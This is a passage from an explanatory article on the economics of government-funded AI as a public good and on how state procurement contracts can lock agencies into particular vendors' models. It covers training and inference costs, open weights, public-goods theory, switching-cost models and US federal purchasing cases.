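# Government-Funded AI as a Public Good, and the Risks of State Procurement That Favours Particular Models

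## What it means for a state to fund or to buy AI

Governments pay for artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They fund research, computing power and sometimes whole models, hoping that the results will serve many more people than those who did the work. Ministries, armies, hospitals and town councils also buy access to models that companies own.

People disagree about whether public funding for AI buys broad benefits that markets would not supply, or pays for a smaller and later copy of what companies are building anyway. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly built AI, takes the first view. It argues that a few firms control the technology without being accountable to the public, and that the cost of computing and data keeps others out. When the state buys AI, the worry is that it entrenches particular models. An early contract may lead officials to use one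 company's product by habit until it is too expensive to replace, or politicians may steer contracts towards firms they favour.

### What the money pays for

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term in 2021 because the way of building AI had changed. Developers used to train a separate model for each task, but now they train one general model and specialise it, according to IEEE's *Foundation models*. Many products therefore depend on a few base models, and a defect in a base model turns up in every product built on it. A product also includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

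A model is a network of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Training is usually the largest expense. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of development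 cost, and research staff for most of the rest.

Later tuning means training a finished model further on narrower material, such as a collection of radiology images. This can be cheap for someone adapting an existing model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that no fine-tuning run during the development of Moshi, a speech model, used more than the equivalent of one chip working for one month. Moshi is only one example, and a fairly small model. The leading companies now get much of their improvement from the second stage of training, and they spend a good deal more on human labour and computing for it.

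Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Each request uses computing power, so the cost grows with use. Vendors measure use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. They usually quote a price in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), input prices ranged from one cent to nearly $100 per million tokens, depending on the model.

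*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats the two main costs together. In simplified form, the lifetime cost of a model is

C = T + cQ

where T is the one-time cost of training, c the cost of producing one token, and Q the number of tokens the model produces over its life. Suppose one model costs ΔT more to train than another of equal quality but saves Δc on every token. It repays the difference after ΔT/Δc tokens. To take invented figures, an extra $10 million of training that saves $1 per million tokens pays for itself after ten trillion tokens. The formula also shows a trap for public budgets. A one-off grant can cover T, but someone has to go on paying cQ for as long as people use the model, and a service that is free to every citizen has little control over Q.

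The cost of running frontier models can rise even though the price of a token generally declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running them on standard tests was growing 3- to 18-fold a year, since the best results can take much more inference per problem. Models also need upkeep. Their knowledge ages and their reliability can slip as conditions change, so someone has to keep testing them, updating them and connecting them to fresh information.

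### Who holds the weights

The main models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay secret. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as examples. A fully open model, such as Apertus 1.5 or OLMo from the research institute Ai2, comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. Fully open models are much rarer than the other kinds (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

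People still disagree about how much training data others must be able to share for a model to count as open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, accepts training data that a developer documents but cannot share. A stricter European proposal would require that others be free to redistribute all the training data. The German–English model Soofi S falls between the two. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the model's training mixture, but that the remainder includes a text collection under a commercial licence.

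A government that has a model's weights on its own machines depends less on suppliers, who can no longer withdraw the model or change it overnight. It still pays for inference and upkeep, though to different people. It also still has to trust the developer to some degree. Zingg, Tramèr and their co-authors point out that outsiders cannot readily confirm that a set of weights came from the data published alongside it, because training the same model twice gives different results.

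### Four ways for a state to pay

| What the state pays for | Who owns the result | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and computing time for researchers | Usually the researchers or their university | Anyone, as far as the researchers publish |
| A model built in a public institution | The institution | Whoever its licence admits, often everyone |
| Subsidies to chosen firms | The firm | The firm's customers, unless the subsidy carries conditions |
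| Access to a company's model | The company | The officials whom the contract covers, while it lasts |

Grants are the most common form of government funding for AI in the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 22,364 federal AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median of about $304,000. A grant of that size pays for a small research project but is far less than the cost of a frontier model. Some programmes provide computing time instead of money, such as Empire AI, a partnership between New York State and universities there.

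Public institutions have also built models themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, released Falcon 180B, and Singapore's SEA-LION project brings governments and companies together to build models for Southeast Asian languages. Advocates call such work public AI, but they disagree about what the term requires. The Public AI Network wants access for everyone, ultimate control by the public, and funding that sustains the results permanently. A looser definition, which a writer for Aspen Digital takes from Joshua Tan of the research group Metagov, covers any system that is publicly accessible, publicly funded, publicly provided *or* under a public body. A model that a ministry pays for once and then abandons would meet only the looser definition.

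A subsidy can take the form of cash, a cheap loan, tax relief or land. The state picks one or more firms and hopes for jobs, exports or a domestic supplier. A 2025 US executive order on AI exports is a mild case, and the firms involved keep their technology. As Stanford HAI describes it, the Commerce Department chooses priority export packages from proposals by industry groups and helps them get federal financing.

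When a government buys access to AI, it gets a licence, and the wording of that licence determines much of what it can do with the AI and its outputs. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. Most of the contracts were for services that the vendor supplies continuously, and few were for a product that the agency keeps. In one case, officials at the federal disaster agency could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners, even though the agency had paid for them, because it had not secured the necessary data rights when it signed the contract.

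### How a government purchase works

Procurement is how a government body buys goods and services. The agency writes down what it needs, known as the requirement, and studies what the market offers. It then invites bids, compares them, negotiates, and awards the contract to one or more suppliers. After that it supervises the work, and when the term ends it renews the contract, holds a new competition or stops. The process is slow. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years, and that by then an agency is no longer buying innovation.

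AI makes several steps in the process harder. Agencies can acquire AI without having written a requirement for it. The General Services Administration (GSA) bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that no requirement had mentioned. Competing bids are hard to judge without technical staff, and veterans' officials said they had struggled to set criteria for comparing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes state and local governments acquiring AI when they renew older contracts for technology to which vendors have since added AI features. Some of the contracts in its analysis span a decade or more.

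A government can also give a contract directly to one supplier without holding a competition, which is called a sole-source award. US rules allow this in specific circumstances, such as when only one supplier can meet the need or when the need is too urgent to allow any delay, and officials normally have to justify the choice in writing.

More often, the agency relies on a competition or negotiation that someone else has already held. Federal agencies can order from GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a set of catalogues with approved vendors and established prices. One state may run a competition and negotiate a contract that other states then adopt. This saves months of work, but it also spreads the same terms, good or bad, across many governments. The Defense Department can also use an "other transaction agreement", which is largely exempt from the ordinary purchasing rules. In July 2025 it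 used these agreements, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to bring in four leading AI companies. Such agreements offer flexibility to firms that do not usually sell to the government, but GAO objects that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

GSA buys on behalf of the rest of the government and negotiates the catalogues and shared contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes instructions that agencies must follow when they buy. In April 2025, OMB issued its guidance on acquiring AI and GSA launched OneGov, a programme of government-wide deals with technology vendors. OMB told agencies in July to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, and in August GSA reported OneGov agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single negotiation can now set terms for offices that used to bargain separately. One senior GSA official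 warned against choosing too early, comparing the market to the search engines of the early 2000s and advising agencies not to commit to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves.

### Public and private money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings, chips and other capital goods in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that they are expected to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion and Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, according to company filings and earnings calls cited in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

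Public AI budgets are far smaller than the four companies' spending. Stanford HAI estimates that the US federal government spent about $5.9 billion on AI in 2024: $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in other agreements. Chang's comparison implies that the four companies spent roughly $240 billion that year, around forty times as much. The European countries in Stanford HAI's count committed $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, an amount the four companies now spend in about two days. These comparisons are rough, because company capital spending pays for data centres that do much besides AI and the European figure leaves out grants, but no plausible correction would close the gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a single one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, about twice what Stanford HAI records for all US federal AI spending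 from 2013 to 2024.

The US government seems to be shifting from funding AI towards buying it. In 2024 it put about six times as much into AI grants as into contracts and other agreements. For 2026, Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that agencies have committed $7.2 billion in contract money, and that the contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used every option in them. The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of that potential value, almost 99%, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). Agencies may never spend most of the potential sum, and the 2024 and 2026 figures do not form a series because Stanford HAI, the source for 2024, counts differently from Brookings. Even so, the committed money alone exceeds what the government gave in AI grants in 2024.

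## Economic theory: when an AI model is a public good

Economists define a public good by two properties of the good itself, regardless of whether a government or a company provides it. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often call anything that helps the public a public good.

A public good is non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use doesn't leave less for others, and non-excludable if no one can keep others from using it. Paul Samuelson described the first property in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. National defence is the usual example of a public good, since it protects every resident, including those who would rather not pay. Food is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. Two people cannot eat the same grain of rice, and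 a seller can withhold it. A film in a cinema is a club good, because the audience can share it but the owner can turn people away.

Technology and law can move a good from one class to another. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to any radio station, but digital broadcasters can shut people out. Land is excludable mainly because courts enforce the owner's rights.

### Which parts of a model people can share

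An AI model has several parts, and they fall into different classes.

| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research findings | No | Hardly, unless someone patents them | Public good |
| Published training data | No | Partly, through copyright and licences | Close to a public good |
| Published weights | No | Partly, through licences | Close to a public good |
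| A closed model behind a paid interface | No, until it is congested | Yes | Club good |
| Inference | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A million people can download the same weights, and the last copy works as well as the first. But computing power that serves one inference request is unavailable for another. Subscribers to a closed model share its weights without using them up, and the company admits only those who accept its price and terms, so the model is a club good.

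*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls language models "quasi-public goods". In their theory, a model is non-rival until it becomes congested, and its owner chooses how excludable to make it. A company keeps making its model more closed until the extra profit today no longer outweighs the later loss of users, outside ideas and reputation. Because the company ignores benefits to people who never pay it, the model ends up more closed than is best for society. This conclusion depends on openness bringing large benefits to outsiders, which is plausible for research tools but hard to measure.

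### Samuelson's condition

When people buy a private good, each unit goes to one person, so it is worth producing if that person values it at more than its cost. Everyone can use the same unit of a non-rival good, so the values have to be added up. Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good is

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MBᵢ is what person i would gain, in money, from a little more of the good, and MC is the cost of providing that little more. For a model, "a little more" might mean better Swedish. If the improvement is worth $2 to each of five million speakers, it justifies spending up to $10 million, although no single speaker would pay more than $2.

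Sometimes the choice is whether to provide a good at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each pay 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each gains 25. But if only Sally pays, Bob gains 100 and she loses 50. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and they get no station. This is the free-rider problem, and many economists take it as a reason for governments to pay for public goods out of taxes.

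Governments have trouble applying the condition, though, because they cannot observe what a good is worth to each person, and people who expect to be taxed according to their answers have reason to understate it. The value of free model weights is harder still to estimate because there is no price to infer it from. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, so a dollar of public spending costs society somewhat more than a dollar.

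### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) applied this kind of reasoning to research. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* treats invention as the production of information. Information costs little to pass on once it exists, so society gets the most from it if everyone can have it free, but then the inventor earns nothing. A patent or trade secret lets the inventor earn a return, but it excludes people who could have used the invention at almost no cost to anyone. A market therefore tends to produce too little invention and to underuse what it does produce.

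Arrow expects companies to underinvest in research partly because it is risky and nobody can fully insure it. Insurance that paid out for every failed project would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. Companies also struggle to capture the value of what they learn. Using an idea tends to reveal it, and employees take ideas with them to new jobs. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to buy it.

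The shortfall is worst for basic research, whose main use is in other people's research. Arrow imagines someone discovering that a metal resists heat. This encourages another inventor to test related metals, and he finds a better one. In principle the second inventor owes the first something, but under any workable patent law it would be impossible to trace all such debts. Economists call these unpaid benefits spillovers.

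Royalties would not fully solve the problem even if inventors could collect them easily. In Arrow's model, an inventor who lowers an industry's costs slightly can take the whole saving as a royalty. If the saving is much bigger, it is profitable to let the product's price fall so that more is sold, and customers then keep part of the benefit. The market is therefore biased particularly against major inventions.

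In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) looks back on both papers. In his own, he had also argued that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories, which are more used to publishing their findings in full. He later came to think that "market failure" did not fully explain public science, because it accounts for universities only by what companies do badly. But he still held that technology advances fastest when many people with competing ideas can work from open science. For AI, this supports shared data, tools and findings more than a single national model.

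Not every economist accepts the case for public research money. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections but concludes that the evidence supports the general presumption in favour of public funding. Arrow did not settle how much a government should spend, or how it can keep recipients efficient when it pays their costs whatever they produce. On how much to spend, he could only suggest raising or lowering the budget according to past returns, which economists have since tried to measure.

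### A worked example

Suppose that training a model costs $50 million and that a million people would each gain $80 from it over its life. These figures are invented and leave out running costs for now. The total gain is $80 million, which is $30 million more than the training cost, so the model is worth building.

A company would compare the $50 million cost with its own revenue. If it can capture 40% of the $80 million gain, it receives $32 million in revenue and makes a net loss of $18 million, so it does not build the model. It would have to capture 62.5% to break even. A government can justify the project because it also counts the other $48 million. Even if each dollar of tax costs the economy $1.30, the total cost is $65 million, which is still less than the gain.

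Now suppose each person makes 1,000 requests and each request costs two cents to compute. Running the model adds $20 million, which raises the total cost to $70 million and reduces the surplus to $10 million. At three cents a request, there would be no surplus.

The price to users also matters. If requests are free, people will make some that are worth less than the two cents they cost. Suppose everyone makes another 1,000 requests, worth half a cent each on average. The benefits rise by $5 million and the costs by $20 million, so the $10 million surplus becomes a $5 million loss. A charge of two cents a request would prevent this and cover the running costs, but it would contribute nothing towards training. The theory therefore suggests paying for training out of taxes, giving the weights away, and charging users for the computing or limiting how much they get free.

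### Why open weights may not be enough

Free weights are of little use to someone who cannot afford to run them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), several of whom belong to the Public AI Network, build their case on this in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*. They compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide. Large models are expensive to host, unlike most open-source software.

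Tan and colleagues also list things that downloading a model does not provide. Companies keep the user feedback that helps them improve their models, along with much of the later training that makes a model useful. Some licences are restrictive, and Meta's licence for Llama allows the company to revoke it. Without the training data, outsiders cannot reproduce a model or check many of its developer's claims. They therefore want public money for inference, later training and data as well as for the first training run. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, already pools donated computing from several countries to offer free access to Apertus and other public models.

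This account convincingly explains why open weights reach fewer people than open-source software does, but it does not show that inference is a public good. Inference is rival, so Samuelson's condition gives no reason to provide it free, and a subsidy needs some other justification. Spillovers are one justification when the users are researchers who publish their results, and fairness may be another for people who could not otherwise afford the service.

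### A public option as a yardstick

Another argument for public AI rests on the market power of a few companies, and would hold even if models were private goods. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, note that Microsoft, Google and Amazon control about two-thirds of the market for the cloud computing used to develop AI. They propose a public option, a government AI service that people could use or ignore, as they can the postal service. Companies would then have to match or beat it on price, quality and conduct. If the public service charged two cents for an adequate answer, a company charging five would have to offer something worth the extra three cents.

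A public model could improve companies' conduct in a similar way. It would learn from public-domain works, licensed material and data that citizens had agreed to share, and its developers would follow public-sector labour standards. If the model worked well, companies would find it harder to argue that they had to take text without permission. Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* likewise presents the public option as a counterbalance to company models rather than a replacement for them.

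Supporters of public AI disagree about how much the state would have to own. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* leaves chips, data centres and most applications to companies, and asks the government to direct model development. The essay rejects buying models from companies instead, because a buyer learns little about how they were trained and has little control over the training. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, also want the government to own data centres and employ its own experts. They would regulate private AI rather like a utility, for example by separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, and requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms.

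Their main concern is independence, because a government that relies on a handful of suppliers is exposed to the decisions of those suppliers' owners. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. They argue that an in-house model would hold down suppliers' prices even if the public never used it, because officials could do the work themselves when bids were too high. They also point out that AI safety research is a public good in the economic sense, so companies are likely to spend too little on it.

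The benchmark argument works only if companies have market power and the public service is good enough to threaten it. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts both conditions. He works in the AI infrastructure business and was previously a contractor in government supercomputing. Sitaraman and Pascal see too little competition in AI, while Lockwood sees one of the fiercest races in the history of industry. Arrow's theory supports Sitaraman and Pascal's general point that a protected monopolist has less reason to innovate, since a new product partly replaces profits it already earns. But several developers now compete at the frontier, so that point applies better to chips and cloud computing than to models.

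Funding is a problem for the second condition. Sanders and colleagues suggest an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. That annual budget would buy about 4% of a one-gigawatt data centre. An agency of that size could offer a decent basic service and so put pressure on the price of routine work, but it could hardly set the standard for the most capable models.

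### Objections to building public models

Companies already release capable weights for free, which reduces the value a public model adds in the worked example. The $80 gain per person assumed that people would otherwise have no model. If a company's free model already provides $70 of that gain, the public model adds only $10 per person, or $10 million in total, and is no longer worth $50 million.

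Tan and colleagues reply that companies can stop offering open models and free tools at any time. They cite reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's Llama models, as the company turned towards closed ones, and that Alibaba withdrew free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Downloaded weights usually remain usable, so the risk is mostly of missing the next generation. On this view, a public model is a kind of insurance, whose value depends on how likely companies are to stop and how long a government would need to catch up. Keeping a skilled team and good data ready might provide much of that insurance for less than the cost of a frontier model. Companies also leave some needs unmet. Researchers in Sweden, for example, built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT had performed poorly in Scandinavian languages.

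Models also age quickly. Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. If the $80 million of benefits were spread evenly over four years and a better free model appeared after two, the public model would have delivered $40 million, less than it cost to train. Schneier on Security concedes that public AI might be of lower quality and improve more slowly, but argues that wider access would be worth it. That argument is weak where people can get a better model for little or no money. It is stronger for data and research findings, which stay useful longer than any one set of weights and which, under Arrow's theory, companies have the least reason to supply.

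Critics doubt that governments can work fast enough. Nighohossian points to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the US health insurance website, and to the billions of dollars the tax service needed to modernise its systems. Lockwood thinks hiring would be the worst obstacle, because competitive salaries would exceed the president's and ambitious engineers would dislike an organisation that makes decisions by consensus. He also asks what would happen to a data centre full of costly chips when Congress fails to pass a budget.

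Sitaraman and Pascal respond by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. They add that rebuilding the government's technical ability would be worthwhile in itself. Lockwood objects that governments have led where there was no commercial interest, as with the Moon landings, whereas AI already attracts enormous private investment. Warp Speed is the closest of these precedents to AI, and in that case the government paid companies to develop and make the vaccines. It shows that public money can speed up a commercial technology, but not that the state should build the product. Lockwood prefers partnerships like those that already run the national supercomputing centres. Sanders and his co-authors would also let their proposed agency hire contractors, so the two sides are closer on method than their language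 suggests.

Public spending might also displace private investment. Chips and engineers are scarce, and Nighohossian warns that the government would have to compete for both against the richest companies in history. If it hired people who would have built something similar elsewhere, taxpayers would bear the cost and gain little. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to complement private investment. Lockwood sees "zero threat" of crowding out, but only because he expects the public version to compete poorly.

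These positions pose a dilemma for supporters of the public option. A service strong enough to force prices down would take customers and profits from companies and might reduce their investment, but one too weak to take business from them would not lower prices. Public AI budgets are small compared with company spending, so weakness currently looks like the more likely problem. Grants for research that companies would not have funded largely avoid the dilemma, because such work has few private competitors.

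The hardest objection to answer is that public AI would be political, because somebody has to decide which sources a model relies on and which values it reflects. Nighohossian suggests that the relative weight of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* might change with the party in power, and that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres. Sitaraman and Pascal describe public AI as free from conflicts of interest, which Lockwood calls absurd given how American campaigns are financed. They do admit that the government has abused surveillance powers, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Sanders and colleagues say that an essential technology cannot be uprooted every four to eight years, but they do not explain what would stop a new administration from doing so.

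Tan and colleagues suggest templates for a more protected institution, including the particle physics laboratory CERN and the European Research Council. Several governments fund each, which makes it harder for any one government to take control. Publishing the weights would also help. If a new government ordered changes to a public model, anyone with the hardware could keep running the earlier version and compare the two. People who relied on a state-hosted chatbot would not have this protection, because its operators could change the answers for everyone at once.

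## Economic theory: how a contract turns one model into the default

A government that buys access to a company's model avoids most of the difficulties of building one, but it may later find the company hard to leave. Economists analyse this problem in terms of switching costs. Paul Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) that these arise whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. In the extreme case, called vendor lock-in, switching costs are so high that the buyer stays with a supplier it would no longer choose. The model it started with has then become the default, which officials use unless they take steps to choose another.

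### What it costs to change models

Switching to another model takes work, even if the rival is as good and cheaper, because an agency has usually built a lot around the model it already has. Staff write prompts, the instructions they give a model, and adjust them until the answers come out right. Those prompts may work less well on another model, so someone has to test and rewrite them. Engineers connect the model to case files and databases through the vendor's own interface. They may also build agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, and an agent that depends on one vendor's tools needs rebuilding before it can run on another's.

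Staff expertise and security rules also make it harder to switch vendors. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the US military, describes technical teams that specialise in one vendor's tools, and users who learn a model's quirks and how far to trust it. That trust does not carry over to a new model. Few vendors have the security clearance for classified work, and secrecy makes it hard to try alternatives. The paper also mentions the US Department of Agriculture, which paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs.

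Buyers incur some switching costs only once. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes learning costs from transaction costs. Employees who have learnt two systems can move between them without relearning either, whereas closing one account and opening another costs something every time. An agency that regularly uses a second model has therefore already done some of the learning needed to leave the first. Vendors can also create switching costs by contract, for example by charging customers to take their data out of a cloud service. Ramsay Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* suggests that agencies prohibit these charges in their contracts.

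### A bargain followed by a high price

In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical vendors compete for one buyer over two periods and cannot commit to future prices. Let c be the cost of serving the buyer for one period and s the buyer's switching cost. In the second period a rival would sell at c, but the buyer would also have to spend s on moving, so the incumbent can charge just under c + s. Both vendors see this coming. Each will give up as much as s in the first period to win a buyer who later brings in an extra s, and competition pushes the first price down to c − s. Over the two periods the buyer pays

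(c − s) + (c + s) = 2c

which is what it would have paid with no switching cost at all. Economists call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, although in this simplest case the buyer loses nothing overall.

Suppose a vendor offers an agency an AI assistant for $1 per employee in the first year. A rival has committed to charging $240 per employee a year, and switching vendors would cost another $200 per employee. In the second year, the incumbent can therefore charge up to $440 per employee before the agency would save money by leaving. These figures are invented, though the $1 price resembles the one-dollar deals that GSA announced in August 2025. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) criticises those deals for making the government dependent on two companies.

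| Cost per employee | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor with the one-dollar offer | $1 | up to $440 | up to $441 |
| Rival with a fixed price | $240 | $240 | $480 |
| Competing vendors in the simplest theory, if c is $240 | $40 | $440 | $480 |

Even at the highest price the incumbent can charge, the agency pays $39 less per employee than it would have paid the rival. An agency that plans ahead can therefore benefit by taking the offer and setting money aside for the second year. The vendor loses $39 per employee if its costs are also $240 a year. It might still make the offer if its costs are lower or it expects the deal to bring in more than two years' fees.

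The $440 price also depends on the rival offering no discount in the second year. If the rival made its own one-dollar offer that year, the incumbent could charge no more than $201. Farrell and Klemperer analyse a longer version in which new vendors can always enter and buyers stay for many periods. Let φ be the chance that a buyer is still in the market next year, and δ the value today of a dollar received next year. New buyers then pay c − φδs, and established ones pay c + (1 − φδ)s. If φδ is 0.9, the agency in the example would pay $60 in the first year and $260 in each later year. The markup is only $20 because rivals keep offering large discounts to win the agency. If an agency goes on paying a markup close to its full switching cost, its vendor probably has no serious rival for the contract.

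### When lock-in costs the buyer more

Growth in use can easily turn the bargain into a loss, because the discount covers only the first year's users and the markup applies to everyone who uses the product later. Suppose 1,000 employees use the assistant in the first year and 3,000 in the second, and moving each of them to the rival would cost $200. The agency pays $1,000 in the first year and up to $1.32 million in the second, while the rival would have charged $960,000 for both years. At these prices, growth of about 20% is enough to cancel the saving.

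In theory, vendors competing for a growing customer would offer a bigger discount. But to compensate the agency fully in this example, the winner would have to pay it $360 for every first-year employee. Farrell and Klemperer point out that vendors have good reason to avoid such prices, because they attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. Vendors may instead spend their expected profits on marketing, in which case the buyer never gets that money back.

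Switching costs can also keep an agency on a worse model. Suppose a new model appears in the second year, also at $240, and its answers are worth $150 more per employee each year. Moving costs $200, so an agency that looks only one year ahead stays with the incumbent. It still benefits a little from the competition, because the incumbent can now charge no more than $290. If the advantage lasted three years, it would be worth $450 and the agency ought to move, but annual budgets discourage this because the whole cost of moving falls in the first year.

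An incumbent can also lower quality instead of raising its price. For AI, that could mean slower answers, or a cheaper model behind the same product name. Capping the renewal price does not prevent this. Farrell and Klemperer warn that a contract which fixes prices but leaves quality open may be worse for the buyer than no long-term contract, because the vendor can still exploit the buyer and may do so more wastefully.

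In the simplest theory of lock-in, it makes no difference whether officials are short-sighted, because vendors who think ahead still bid the first price down to c − s. Problems arise when the discount and the markup fall on different budgets. A central office may negotiate the first price and leave each agency to pay for renewal, or one administration may take credit for a bargain that its successor has to pay for. The official who signs then compares $1 with $240 and has little reason to worry about the $440. A sole-source award is worse, because a vendor without competitors can charge the later markup without first offering the discount.

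### What a large buyer can do about it

Economists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices on average. Farrell and Klemperer think they usually do, because vendors with many attached customers would rather profit from them than compete hard for each other's, and buyers who expect to stay for years are less swayed by a temporary price cut. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dube, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) finds that adding switching costs to a pricing model may lower long-run prices. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* concludes that switching costs can raise prices while one firm dominates but sharpen competition once firms are of similar size, so they should worry regulators only in concentrated markets. It is somewhat reassuring, then, that several companies build leading AI models, but an office that handles secret material can buy only from those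 with clearance, and its market may be very concentrated.

Most of this theory also assumes small buyers who accept the prices they are offered, whereas a government can bargain. *Managing Switching Costs in Multiperiod Procurements with Strategic Buyers* (Lewis and Yildirim, 2005) shows that a large buyer may even gain from switching costs. In its example, two suppliers each have either high or low costs each year, and the buyer cannot see which. The buyer offers the incumbent a low price and threatens to replace it. An incumbent that loses the contract is unlikely to regain it soon, because switching back would also cost the buyer money, so it accepts less now to protect its future profits.

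Suppose each supplier's yearly cost is equally likely to be $200 or $280, switching suppliers costs $40, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. By their formulas, the buyer's total cost over all future years is $2,340, compared with $2,600 if switching were free. This saving disappears when there are many suppliers, since competition then keeps prices down anyway. It also depends on suppliers believing the buyer's threat to switch, and they won't believe it from an agency whose services would stop during the move.

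In the 1970s, the US General Services Administration (GSA) was widely believed to ignore switching costs when it compared bids for mainframe computers. Agencies complained that this forced them into expensive conversions, and around 1979 GSA began adding estimates of those costs to the bids of incompatible vendors. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, argue that the old practice had some merit, because a buyer that commits to ignoring switching costs forces the incumbent to bid as if its customers could switch at no cost. When the buyer counts those costs, the incumbent can raise its bid by the same amount.

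Suppose, in their model, that one vendor can supply an office for $200, another can do so for $240, and switching between them costs $200. An office that already uses the cheaper vendor pays $440 if GSA counts switching costs, because the vendor only has to match its rival's $240 plus the cost of switching. It pays $240 if GSA ignores them. An office that already uses the more expensive vendor pays $400 if GSA counts switching costs and $440 if GSA ignores them, because the office then has to switch. With these numbers, ignoring switching costs saves the government money as long as fewer than five in six offices already use the more expensive vendor.

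All offices share the gains from the policy but only a few bear the conversion costs, so complaints from those few are not evidence that it has failed. Cabral and Greenstein also find cases where the best rule is to count part of the switching cost, about a fifth in one of their simulations. Greenstein (1993) found in *Did Installed Base Given an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* that incumbents did have an advantage in practice. The approach suits AI less well if switching does lasting damage to a service, because Cabral and Greenstein's model treats the vendors' products as equally good and switching as a one-time expense.

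### How a default spreads beyond government

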